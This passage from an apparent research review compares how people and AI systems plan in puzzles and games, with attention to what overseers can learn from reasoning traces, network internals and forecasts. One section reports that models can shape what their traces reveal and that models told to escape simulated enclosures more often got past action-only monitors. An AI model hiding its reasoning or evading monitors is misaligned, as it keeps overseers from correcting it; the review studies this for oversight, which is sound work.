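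Even so, the match is incomplete, because dead-end filling would work from the starting points where DT-Net made errors. The network must have learned something slightly different. New networks trained on some mazes with loops handled loops better but did worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer identify their method. An overseer who preferred the network with the most understandable method would have chosen the one that failed on loops.

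Dead-end filling is easy to understand, but an observer would find it hard to follow a route as it develops. A person tracing a path completes it piece by piece, while dead-end filling removes squares all over the maze, so the route becomes clear only as the other squares disappear. DT-Net's internal activity also doesn't clearly show when it has finished. After thousands of repetitions, the activity usually keeps switching between two states, even though the answer is correct and no longer changes.

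More recent networks still make mistakes on mazes of moderate size. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) lists scores between 74.5 and 86.7 per cent for three of them on mazes 30 squares wide. Its own system solved all 1,000 test mazes by sending out a wave from the goal that reaches each square after a time equal to its distance from the goal. The system therefore works backward in every direction at once, whereas a person's gaze moves back along one route.

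### What a network shows without being opened

People see sharply only in a small area and have to move their eyes, so an eye tracker can continuously record what they are examining. Mini's agent and DT-Net take in the whole maze at once and produce no such record. An observer can see the Sokoban agent circling but can't tell from this which route it is considering. To learn more, an overseer needs access to the network's activity and a tested way to interpret it. That takes much more work than eye tracking, but it can also reveal more, since the arrows in the Sokoban network show whole routes for several boxes while gaze shows one place at a time.

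Some newer designs come closer to having a gaze. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes a network that works through a series of internal steps and chooses which parts of the picture to attend to at each one. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) describes a successor that takes 50 such steps on a maze 39 squares wide and predicts a complete route at every step. It got the whole route right in 61.6 per cent of mazes, compared with 37.4 per cent for the earlier design. An overseer could watch the predicted route change if the developer made the intermediate predictions available, but those predictions might still be misleading, as Leela's intermediate choices were.

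Language models can leave a written record of their planning. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) found that every model it tested solved pictures of mazes by turning them into text grids and then trying paths square by square. This was clearest in the Claude models, whose reasoning traces were visible. On the hardest mazes, GPT-5.5 at a medium setting solved four out of ten. It tended to run out of tokens on the longest paths and answer that the goal was unreachable. Someone who saw only that answer could mistake an unfinished search for proof that no route existed.

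## The Game of 24: spoken thought and written reasoning

People can talk and language models can write while they work through a puzzle. The Game of 24 is convenient for studying what they say and write because anyone can check the arithmetic in each step. The player gets four numbers and has to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once.

Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8. A player working forward combines two of them and looks at what remains. Adding the two 8s gives 16, adding 4 gives 20, and adding 7 gives 27, which is too much. Multiplying 8 by 4 gives 32, and subtracting the other 8 gives 24, but the 7 is still unused. Each operation turns two numbers into one, so every complete attempt takes three steps. At the first step, there are six pairs and six ways to combine each pair, counting both orders for subtraction and division. That makes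 36 options at the first step, followed by 18 at the second and 6 at the third. Multiplying these gives 3,888 possible sequences, some of them duplicates.

A player working backward starts from 24. Since 24 is 4 times 6, the player only needs to make 6 from 7, 8 and 8. Dividing 8 by 8 gives 1, and 7 minus 1 is 6, so one answer is 4 × (7 − 8/8). The subgoal cuts the remaining search to 108 lines. Subgoals can also lead to a dead end. For example, 24 is also 8 times 3, and 7 − 4 makes 3, but that leaves an 8 unused. The player would have to notice that 4 + 7 − 8 also makes 3 and uses all the remaining numbers.

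### Turning speech into a search graph

Wurgaft and colleagues chose 200 problems of varying difficulty and gave ten to each of their 640 speaking participants, with three minutes per problem. Software detected silence and reminded people to keep talking. Even so, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings, nearly one in five, contained nothing relevant to the task. After removing these and making some smaller exclusions, the researchers had 4,947 usable trials from 541 people. If people tend to go quiet when an answer comes to them at once, or when they are completely stuck, the usable trials overrepresent thinking that is easy to say aloud.

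A speech recognition program transcribed the recordings, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each transcript into a search graph. Each point in the graph is a set of numbers still available, and each arrow is an operation. In the example, dividing 8 by 8 is an arrow from (4, 7, 8, 8) to (1, 4, 7). A subgoal is an arrow that runs backward, from 24 to numbers that would produce it, such as 4 and 6.

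Two of the researchers also coded 50 trials by hand, which took them a little over eight hours on average. At that pace, one person would need 816 hours to code the whole set. Claude finished it in under two hours, at a cost of $74. Its graphs matched the human coders' graphs less closely than the human coders' graphs matched each other, so they are better evidence about averages than about any one person. The graphs also omit some planning, such as the remark "There has to be some multiplication here," because it doesn't correspond to any arrow.

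Largely the same problems were hard whether or not people spoke their thoughts aloud. The share of people who solved each problem correlated at 0.79 between speakers and silent players, close to the 0.83 between two random halves of the speakers. The silent control group had only 60 people.

### Rare subgoals and forgotten division

People seldom worked backward aloud. A subgoal appeared in 445 trials, or 9.0 per cent, and 58 per cent of participants never set one. Most subgoals were products like 4 times 6, and 12 per cent were sums. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that products are easier to think of because only four pairs of whole numbers multiply to 24, while many more add up to it.

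People solved the problem 65 per cent of the time when they set one subgoal, 53 per cent when they set none, and 47 per cent when they set two or more. The researchers could not distinguish the rate for two or more from the rate for none. They think setting several subgoals may be a sign that someone is struggling and that their first attempt failed.

The 12-point advantage is weaker evidence for working backward than it looks. People chose for themselves when to set a subgoal, and some sets of numbers both suggest one and are easy to solve. A player who sees a 4 or an 8 among the starting numbers may look for a 6 or a 3, but the same problem may also be easy for someone who never thinks of 24. A better test would tell some people to start from a factor of 24 and compare them with others on the same problems. The pattern was also weaker or no longer statistically significant when DeepSeek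 V3 or Llama 4 Maverick, rather than Claude, turned the transcripts into graphs. Both made many more coding errors than Claude, and such errors can easily hide a real difference, so their results cast doubt on the finding but don't refute it.

The rarity of subgoals is also surprising given the results from Rush Hour, where a model of backward reasoning predicted most of what people did. Perhaps backward reasoning is easier in Rush Hour because the blocking car is visible. Or people may reason backward in the Game of 24 without saying so. Someone who sees a 4, realizes they need a 6 and looks for a way to make it might say only "seven minus one", which the graph would show as a forward step. The Rush Hour model was fitted to moves, while the Game of 24 graphs came from speech, so the two studies could disagree even if people planned the same way in both.

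The result for division was much clearer. Twenty-nine of the problems can't be solved without it, and people solved 20 per cent of those, compared with 59 per cent of the rest. Of the people who failed a problem that required division, 47 per cent had never tried dividing anything. An observer following along could have noticed this and said "try dividing", which is the kind of timely correction oversight needs. Inferring that players haven't considered division because they haven't mentioned it is riskier than relying on something they did say, but if they did consider it silently, it evidently didn't help.

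The graphs also show that people search in similar ways. They repeated the same sequences of two or three operations far more often than a program that chose legal operations at random. They tried more operations on the problems they failed than on those they solved, presumably because players stop looking once they find the answer.

### The same problems, spoken and written

Reasoning models learn to write their long traces through training that largely rewards correct answers. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) suggests in passing that this training can be seen as applying the principles behind think-aloud protocols. An important difference is that a person asked to think aloud adds speech to thinking that would happen anyway, while a language model uses the words it has already written to produce the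 next one, so the text can be part of the computation. That could make a trace a better record than speech, or it could make it scratch work whose words don't mean what they appear to mean.

The largest direct comparison, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), uses 30 problems written for the study instead of the Game of 24. None of them needs special knowledge. Ten were story problems with a definite answer. Ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, such as what to do about a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. The other ten were open-ended case analyses. The researchers collected 1,346 spoken solutions from people and 450 written ones from 15 language models. GPT-4.1 then scored 28 features of reasoning in each solution as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2).

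Every feature that people used also appeared in the models' traces. After the researchers adjusted for length, 25 of the 28 were more common in the traces. People talked more about their situation and about their own knowledge and limits, while models much more often set out their steps in explicit order. Li, Kargupta and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gap comes from the medium, because people leave practised steps unsaid.

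The records of successful and unsuccessful attempts differ in revealing ways. These are average scores after the adjustment for length:

| Feature | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
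| Working backward from the goal | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Returning to an earlier step | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

When people went wrong, their speech became much less coherent, and they more often said things like "I am not good at this type of problems." The models' traces stayed nearly as coherent when their reasoning failed. A reader who judges reasoning by how coherent it sounds would therefore catch many human failures but few of the models'. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that language models may write locally consistent text by default, whether or not the reasoning has failed.

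The table also shows that a lack of checking is a better warning sign. Incorrect traces scored 0.21 for checking steps, and correct ones 0.79. Part of that difference may come from the type of problem, because the models checked themselves less on open-ended problems. People checked their work about as much on open-ended problems as on well-defined ones. They also talked more about their goals and limits on open-ended problems, while the models talked less about both.

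In both groups, working backward was uncommon, which fits the rarity of subgoals in the Game of 24, but it was somewhat more common in correct attempts. Li, Kargupta and colleagues surveyed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that only 9 per cent examined backward reasoning, compared with 46 per cent that examined step-by-step order.

All of these comparisons call for caution. A language model did the marking, and it may recognise a feature more easily in tidy written text than in transcribed speech. Where a problem had no definite answer, an answer counted as correct if GPT-4.1 accepted it after comparing it with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5. That standard may favour answers that sound like a language model's. The 15 models were also fairly small, with freely available weights, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

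### How long people and models think

Another way to compare people with models is to measure how much thinking a problem takes. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of task and compared people's response times with the number of tokens the models wrote. According to MIT News, arithmetic took the least work for both, and the ARC puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids, took the most.

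*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares human response times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. Across the seven tasks, average response time and average trace length correlated at 0.97, which is less impressive than it sounds because it rests on seven points from very different tasks. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57, meaning that differences in human time account for about a third of the variance in trace length. This within-task figure is more useful to someone watching a model solve a series of similar problems.

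Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that human and model effort also matched when the task was to infer a likely explanation, where nobody can tell how hard a problem is from its logical form. People and models tended to make similar mistakes, and letting the models explore several lines of reasoning made the match in effort closer in all three models tested. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, separated gathering evidence from weighing it, and found that extended reasoning greatly improved how well models weighed it.

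Critics of de Varda's study have mostly accepted the correlation but disputed what it means. Hu and Wang recount an objection by Marin Dujmović, who used the analogy of a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were comparing how much effort problems demand, and did not claim that people and models go through the same steps.

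Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, intervened on the traces by running gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks at different reasoning-effort settings and with no trace at all. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much for single-digit sums as for two-digit ones, although people took longer over the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suspect that the models have simply learned from training examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions.

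Hu and Wang tested arithmetic with 168 problems, compared with Vankov's 12. They compared easier and harder kinds of sum, such as 41 + 32 and 47 + 38, where the second requires carrying a 1. The models wrote longer traces for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problems were written in digits, but not when they were written in words, and the larger of the two models showed the same pattern. A model that simply wrote more whenever a problem looked difficult would be unlikely to show this difference between digits and words.

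The 48 comparisons are 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings, and Hu and Wang found that the setting made almost no difference to trace length in arithmetic, so they provide less evidence than 48 separate comparisons would. The setting seems to cap the trace's length without determining it. This weakens their conclusion that the match with people holds up under changes in effort, since effort hardly changed. It also weakens most of Vankov's conditions. Removing the trace is a much stronger test, and Vankov's finding that the model didn't need the text on most of these tasks still stands.

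An overseer can therefore use trace length to estimate roughly how hard a problem is for the model, but not to learn how the model is solving it. Even the estimate of difficulty may not work for every model. Hu and Wang describe earlier work on models trained to copy a stronger model's traces, a common way to make reasoning models cheaper. The copies still wrote long traces, but the correlation between trace length and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Someone reading the two kinds of trace might not notice any difference.

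### When the words are wrong and the answer is right

Researchers can test whether a trace's meaning matters by training a model on traces that are wrong. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to solve mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a written record of a standard algorithm called A* searching it, and the route. A* follows exact rules, so a program could check every step the model wrote. Models trained on correct records often wrote invalid searches but still gave the right route.

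The researchers then trained other models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the search from a different maze. The swapped records still helped, and these models did about as well as those trained on correct records. On some unfamiliar types of maze, they did better.

An overseer who read one of these traces would be following a search that had no bearing on the maze. The experiment shows that a written search can improve a model's answers without describing how it reaches them. Writing may help because it gives the model more steps of computation, whatever the words are. The experiment does not show that all traces are like this. These models had never learned ordinary language, and training on swapped records did not teach them to attach the usual meaning to the text. A model that has learned what "7 minus 1 is 6" means from many other texts may be more likely to use the sentence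 as written.

Yueqing Hu, who co-wrote *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, raised a related objection to de Varda's study, that a trace might be scaffolding that helps the model produce its next words without representing the computation behind them. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its length to predict human thinking time. Hu and Wang accept this and add that people's verbal protocols aren't fully transparent either. Hu and Wang also argue that pure scaffolding would not follow the difficulty of carrying so closely. That is a fair point about length, but an overseer also needs the content to be right, and a model could write a trace of the right length for a hard sum and fill it with steps it never used.

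### Plans drawn as pictures

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) reports a very different result for a model that produces both text and images. In Sokoban, the model proposes a move, draws the board it predicts, and uses the drawing to choose its next move. After training on puzzles with two boxes, it solved 40 per cent of puzzles with four, while seeing the real board only once every five moves. A version trained on the same puzzles without drawings solved 2 per cent.

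The researchers then replaced the drawings as the agent worked, in Sokoban and in other games:

| What the agent saw instead of its own drawings | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 40% | 37% | 40% |
| Blank images | 1% | 0% | 8% |
| The last real board, repeated | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| The true outcome of each move | 43% | 81% | 69% |
| Version trained without drawings | 2% | 1% | 23% |

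The agent uses what it draws. Blank images must hurt performance partly by confusing the agent, because in the maze it did worse with blanks than the version that had never learned to draw. But confusion can't explain why accurate pictures more than doubled its success in Pacman. A person looking at the drawings would see information that the agent's next move depends on, and could spot a badly drawn board before the agent acted on it.

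The maze transformers could not learn what a search step means from swapped records, whereas the drawing agent learned from pictures that matched the real results of its moves. Stechly and colleagues tested whether training needs meaningful records, while the drawing experiment tested whether a trained agent uses the record it makes. Chen and colleagues' deletions in four-in-a-row were closer to the second test. The models there needed the text about a move's immediate consequences but not the deeper lines.

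### An agent that rejects its own plans

In *Train an Imaginative Agent*, the agent also continued its training on three-box puzzles, with a reward only for solving them. It now had to commit to a complete plan without seeing the real board. Before this stage, it usually decided at the start to write two plans and compare them. By the end, it wrote one plan, judged the result, and wrote a second only if it had declared the first a failure.

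The agent did not always reject its first idea, since it wrote a second plan in only 123 of 400 test puzzles, or 22 to 37 per cent depending on the puzzle type. But in all 123 it called the first plan a "failure", so it may merely have learned to use the word to introduce a second plan.

The researchers carried out each of the 123 rejected plans on the real board, and 120 failed. The agent's verdicts had been much less reliable before the extra training. Across the four types of puzzle, when it compared two plans, it had judged that 32 to 58 per cent of its first plans would fail, but 61 to 85 per cent actually did, so it had let many bad plans pass.

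The reward did not require truthful verdicts. They probably became accurate because the agent relied on them, and it lost the puzzle if it approved a bad plan. This is encouraging for oversight, since a reader could rely on such a verdict for the same reason the agent does. But the figures cover only the plans that the agent rejected, and an overseer would worry more about bad plans that it approved. The check also does not show whether the written verdict causes the agent to continue or only accompanies a decision made elsewhere in the network. Researchers could test this by changing "failure" to "success" in the text and seeing whether the agent still writes another plan.

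Researchers could run a similar check in the Game of 24. They could give language models Wurgaft's 200 problems, turn the traces into the same kind of search graph, and see whether models also neglect division and seldom set subgoals. They could then edit a subgoal in a trace, replacing "make 6" with "make 3", and see whether the model's next steps follow the new subgoal.

### Reasoning that nobody writes down

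A trace can only help an overseer if the model writes one and needs it to reach the answer. Vankov's model answered most of its questions equally well without a trace, though these were fairly easy for it. A strong model might also solve 4, 7, 8 and 8 without a trace and write only 4 × (7 − 8/8). An overseer could check that answer but couldn't tell from it whether the model worked backward from 24 or tried forward steps until one succeeded.

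The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that this ability closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If so, unwritten reasoning will probably keep growing as developers build better models, even if none of them tries to produce it.

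Practised people also leave steps out of what they say, as the chess masters did. An observer can make the task harder until they say the steps aloud again, and can often guess the missing ones from having practised the same skill. It is far less certain that an overseer could guess the steps a language model leaves out, because a network can find a route or weigh two chess moves in ways that no person would.

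Models can also influence what their traces reveal, and the institute found that recent models do this better when asked to. A trace that shows no sign of trouble is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. Traces are still valuable, however. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concludes that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. Probes can recover a plan from the small Sokoban network, but no one has shown that they can recover one from the unwritten reasoning of a leading language model.

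## Recent language models and people in unfamiliar games

In an unfamiliar game, unlike in most of the puzzles so far, players have to work out the rules, and sometimes the goal, as they play. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, compared how people and reasoning models do this, using recordings of 32 adults who learned new video games in a brain scanner.

### Learning games in a brain scanner

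Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level, and later levels added new rules. Objects appeared as coloured squares, and the colours did not indicate what the objects did. In Bait, the player pushes boxes into deadly holes to reach a key and a door. In Chase, the player catches fleeing birds, but a caught bird becomes a carcass, which turns into a predator if another bird touches it. In Helper, the player gets food to other characters. In Lemmings, the player digs tunnels to guide creatures to safety, and in Zelda, the player fetches a key while avoiding moving enemies. The sixth game was one of two defence games, Plaque Attack or Avoid George.

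Botos and colleagues tested eight reasoning models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families. The models received each position as text, with general hints about such games but not the rules, and could reread their earlier reasoning. For comparison, the researchers trained two agents by trial and error. One, DDQN, was model-free, and the other, EfficientZero, learned a model of the game and searched it. They also ran EMPA, a program that infers a game's rules from a hand-written set of possible ones.

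The main behavioural measure was the number of steps before the first win on a level. The researchers calculated how far each agent's distribution of step counts was from people's, on a logarithmic scale where zero means identical. The distance was between 0.28 and 0.65 for the reasoning models, 0.49 for EMPA, and just over 3 for the two trained agents, which needed far more experience.

This measure covers only levels that the player won, so a model can look humanlike on it while winning less often than people do. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched people most closely but was not among the three models that won the most levels. People won 75 per cent of their levels, and the models won between 11 and 65 per cent. But people moved on after a minute whether or not they had won, while a model had to win twice in a row to reach the next level. A second tally in the same paper, which seems to leave out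 levels a player never reached, puts DeepSeek V3.2 at 87 per cent and people at 76. It is therefore unclear whether people or the models were better at the games.

People and models differed more after the first win. People needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, and the models needed 45 to 88. Some Qwen models replayed their first winning route exactly, even when they had described a shorter one in their reasoning. The smaller Qwen models did this even when other characters had moved. Larger Qwen models replayed their routes less often, and DeepSeek's models almost never did.

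### What a match with brain activity shows

For the brain analysis, the researchers gave each model the situations that a person had met in the games, rather than having it play. They recorded the model's internal activity after it had read the position but before it wrote anything. For 21 of the participants, they then fitted a weighted sum of the activity values to predict the scanner signal at each point in the brain, and tested the predictions on levels they had not used to fit the weights.

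The match was closest in visual areas, where the strongest models' predictions had a correlation of 0.07 to 0.10 with the signal. The best trained agent stayed below 0.015. Copies of the Qwen models with random weights did more than six times worse than the originals, so the match depends on what the models learned in training. But a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in the signal. Scanner noise limits how well any model could do, and the researchers could not estimate that limit because no two people played the same way. Studies of people listening to stories report correlations of similar size.

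A model's activity can match a person's brain activity in this way even if the two use different algorithms. In the harbour puzzle, one solver might search forward from the coin and another might work back from the lighthouse, but both have to register whether the traveller is holding a ticket. If part of the brain responds to the ticket, activity from either solver will predict that response. The fitted weights make a match easier still, because they can pick out whatever useful information the network holds and ignore the rest. Brain responses to the map would better distinguish the two solvers, since only the forward solver considers it.

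The researchers' own checks also suggest that the match has little to do with planning. Telling the models the rules of the game should affect how they plan, but it hardly changed the match. Shortening the record of earlier observations to a tenth lowered it only modestly. Botos and colleagues report that models that play more like people tend to predict brain activity better, but a model that reads the board more accurately would probably do better at both. They conclude that they measured similar representations, not similar learning or planning. In their abstract, they make the broader claim that the models are "compelling computational accounts of human learning and decision making".

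### Moves that use up the future

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested planning more directly, with 114 levels from six puzzle games: Rush Hour, Bolt Unscrew, Nut and Bolt, Color Connect, Truck Escape and Maze Paint. Fourteen agents read screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard, with an hour for each of 16 sets of up to ten levels. One person also played and finished every set.

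GPT-6 Astra finished every set but one. Seven of the ten general-purpose models finished no set harder than medium difficulty, and four models built to operate screens finished none. Maze Paint shows the effect of solution length most clearly. The shortest solution to a level averages 8.8 moves on easy levels and 21.7 on hard ones. When the general-purpose models could also write and run code, all ten cleared every easy level, but the share of hard levels they cleared ranged from 10 to 100 per cent.

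Performance declines on long sets partly because a small chance of failure at each level adds up. Kimi K3 passed 92.6 per cent of the levels it reached in the ten-level sets. At that rate it would clear ten in a row 46 per cent of the time, and it did so in four sets out of eight. Failing a long set is therefore weak evidence that an agent looks only a few moves ahead.

Bolt Unscrew gives better evidence. The player frees boards by moving their screws into empty holes. A move that frees a board can open new holes, but a move that frees none uses up a hole. Once no hole is left, the level is lost, and the game gives no warning. On one hard level, an agent and a known solution both removed four boards in three moves, with two holes still empty. The solution's next move freed three more boards and reopened a hole. The agent instead filled the remaining holes and got stuck with 20 of the 24 boards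 still attached. It followed the same path in 10 of 12 retries.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents judge a move by the visible progress it makes rather than the options it leaves. But in 28 of 55 moves that lost a level, the agent predicted in its stated reason that the move would free a board. In those cases, the agent may instead have valued the empty hole but misjudged what the move would do. An overseer who read the stated reason would have to check that prediction against the puzzle.

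The agents also had trouble recognising a lost position. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol 24 lost Bolt Unscrew boards, where the game rejected every move. In two thirds of the runs, it explained the rejections as missed clicks and tried other targets, and it recovered in only eight runs. When the researchers told it that the board was lost, it recovered in 23. But across all the models and hints in this experiment, none of the 153 runs ended with the level finished, and in most of the runs where a model recovered after a hint, it then built a new dead end. Explaining the rules to GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of rules it could state correctly from 43 to 88 per cent, and the share of levels it finished from 50 to 60 per cent. Similarly, models in the Tower of Hanoi experiments knew the method but could not carry it out.

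The comparison with a person is much weaker, because it rests on one human trajectory per setting. On one hard Bolt Unscrew level, both the person and GPT-6 Astra began by filling all four holes, which led to a dead end. The person then changed the opening moves and finished on the third attempt. Astra, with code available, reached the same dead end in its first five attempts and finished on the eighth. On the hardest Nut and Bolt level, where the player moves pieces between stacks, Astra needed 65 changes to the stacks, while the person needed 431 and restarted 17 times. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that agents keep track of a visible state at least as well as people, but are worse at judging which moves preserve options.

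The person reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels. The agents did so in 173 of 439 attempts, though few of them got as far into the hard levels as the person did.

A study with more participants suggests that people can learn to think about future options within a few games. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) had 32 people each play one of three games at least 11 times. In one of these, CircleCat, the player places walls to trap a cat before it reaches the edge of the board. Beginners tend to block the cell nearest the cat, even though a wall further away might close several exits. All nine CircleCat players got better at reducing the number of exits the cat could reach.

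In a small version of Othello, seven of 11 players got better at keeping more moves available to themselves than to their opponent, but this result could easily be chance. Guo and colleagues also tested four agent designs that carry lessons from one game to the next. These agents sometimes improved, but the gains were erratic and often disappeared in later games.

### After a setback

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked at what players change between attempts. They wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that common sense would not suggest. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. Agents and students played each game five or ten times, with 21 to 30 students per game.

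Li and colleagues compared the three highest-scoring people in each game with six versions of an agent built on Claude Opus 5, using only the games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next. They calculated the similarity of two attempts as 2M / (a + b), where a and b are the numbers of actions in each attempt and M is the number in matching stretches. Two ten-action attempts with six matching actions score 0.6. People averaged 0.54 and the agents 0.66. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33 per cent), and agents in 52 of 238 (22 per cent). The researchers infer that people more often change strategy and recover, while agents more often repeat a reliable strategy that may not be the best.

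The evidence on recovery is weak. There are only 39 cases from people, so a gap of 11 points could be due to chance. The researchers also chose these people for their high best scores, which favours players who set new records. One of the six agents kept no memory between attempts, so it could not have learned from a setback. The similarity scores are based on many more attempts, but they cover every pair of consecutive attempts, not just those after a setback.

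The logs contain clear cases of an agent that stopped exploring too soon. In GemForge, players combine ingredients into gems. After one failed combination, an Opus 5 agent wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when 791 were possible. In Bilalić's study, a good enough idea also kept chess players from finding a better one. People sometimes stopped exploring too. In a game about inferring a machine's hidden rules, two of the best human players had almost stopped testing the machine by the fourth attempt, while an Opus 5 agent began writing programs to check its theory and scored 100.

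The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. The best person in each game averaged 84.3 points, slightly ahead of the best agent at 81.8, but the average across all the students was 43.6, below nearly every agent. An overseer who expected an agent to play like a typical student would usually underestimate it.

### Predicting a model by imagining a person

In the newest matched comparison, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on coloured grids that come without instructions. They compared 144 successful playthroughs by people with 119 by language-model agents. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, and people checked samples of its labels.

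An overseer who expected the models to play like people would have been right about several things. People compared the game to a familiar one in 26 per cent of their games, and models did so in 22 per cent. Both often acted to test a specific idea. Both also later corrected about three quarters of their wrong conclusions about the rules, so a mistaken belief early in a game was a poor guide to what the player would believe later.

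An overseer who waited for a model to express confusion would also have missed most of its mistakes. People said they did not understand a rule, without offering an explanation, 79 times, and models did so 29 times. Yet the researchers counted 593 wrong conclusions in the models' records and only 15 in people's. Some of that gap arises because models write their beliefs down as definite claims, which makes errors easier to spot.

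People also seemed to explore more freely. Of the actions they took to gain information, 41 per cent had no particular hypothesis behind them, compared with 11 per cent for the models. But another 36 per cent of the models' actions fell into a mixed category that was almost empty for people, so the true gap may be much smaller.

Earlier expectations about how quickly models solve new games are out of date. The models that Botos and colleagues tested took about as many steps as people to win a new level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The human baseline comes from ten members of the public playing each game for the first time, as *VISTA* (2026) describes. GPT-6.2 has since scored 100 per cent on ARC Prize's leaderboard. An overseer who relied on seeing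 a model make mistakes before it succeeded, as people do, would have little time to step in.

Action counts also omit what a model works out between actions, and Astra's planning there is hard to follow. Its notes include plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which refers to two coloured mechanisms by number. A patient reader could decode that, but ARC Prize could not read Astra's hidden reasoning. At its highest effort setting, Astra scored 98.6 per cent when the system preserved both its notes and this reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its notes.

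## Can people forecast, correct or learn from a stronger planner?

An overseer who can't follow an agent's reasoning might still be able to oversee it by forecasting its actions. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) measured how well a forecaster could do this in Sokoban, and how much access to the agent's internals helped.

### Forecasting the next five moves

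They trained four agents on levels with four boxes:

- MuZero learns a simulator of the game and runs Monte Carlo tree search in it.
- Thinker also learns a simulator, but training rather than a programmer determines how it uses it.
- DRC is the design that Guez and colleagues introduced and in which Bush and colleagues later found a plan.
- IMPALA has no simulator and shows no sign of planning.

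The forecaster was another neural network, which predicted the agent's next five moves from the board and the agent's current move. A forecast counted as correct only if all five moves were right. For MuZero, 40 per cent of forecasts were correct, rising to 87 per cent when the forecaster was also given the line that MuZero's search had visited most. If errors on different moves were independent, these figures would correspond to getting each move right 83 and 97 per cent of the time. Thinker's plans helped about as much. MuZero searches again before every move and can switch to another line, so even a perfect reading of its plan would sometimes give a wrong forecast.

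For DRC and IMPALA, the forecaster was given the network's internal activity instead, and its forecasts improved only moderately. They improved for IMPALA too, so an improvement doesn't show that the forecaster had found a plan. The activity may just have been easier to learn from than the picture of the board. Chung's DRC agents had trained for only 25 million moves, far fewer than those in the original DRC study, so they may have planned less well.

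Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and tried to forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. Access to the plans of MuZero and Thinker improved these forecasts, but access to the activity of DRC and IMPALA did not. The blue square had no effect on the reward, so training did little to make DRC and IMPALA keep track of it. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because people may care about things that training never rewarded or penalised.

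The other way to forecast is to run a copy of the agent in a simulator and watch what it does. When Chung and colleagues did this for DRC and IMPALA, the forecasts were better than those made from MuZero's or Thinker's plans. The overseer does not need to understand the agent's reasoning but does need a good simulator, and the one used here was almost perfect. Chung and colleagues then made accurate simulation harder in three ways. They shrank the simulator, which let the agent push a box through a wall. They also replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with doing nothing, and displayed the agent up to one square from its real position.

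With a poor simulator, forecasts of moves generally lost more accuracy when they came from simulation than when they came from a plan. An agent that sees impossible boards may behave differently than it ever would in the real game, whereas a planning agent can still follow its plan even if it predicted the resulting boards wrongly. Neither method was consistently better for forecasts about the blue square.

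A network scored the 87 per cent after training on 50,000 moves, and people might do much worse with the same plans. Chung and colleagues cite an experiment by Kandul and colleagues in which people predicted other people's performance better than they predicted an agent's. They also warn about false alarms, since an overseer who trusts a wrong forecast might shut down an agent that wasn't about to do any harm.

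### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

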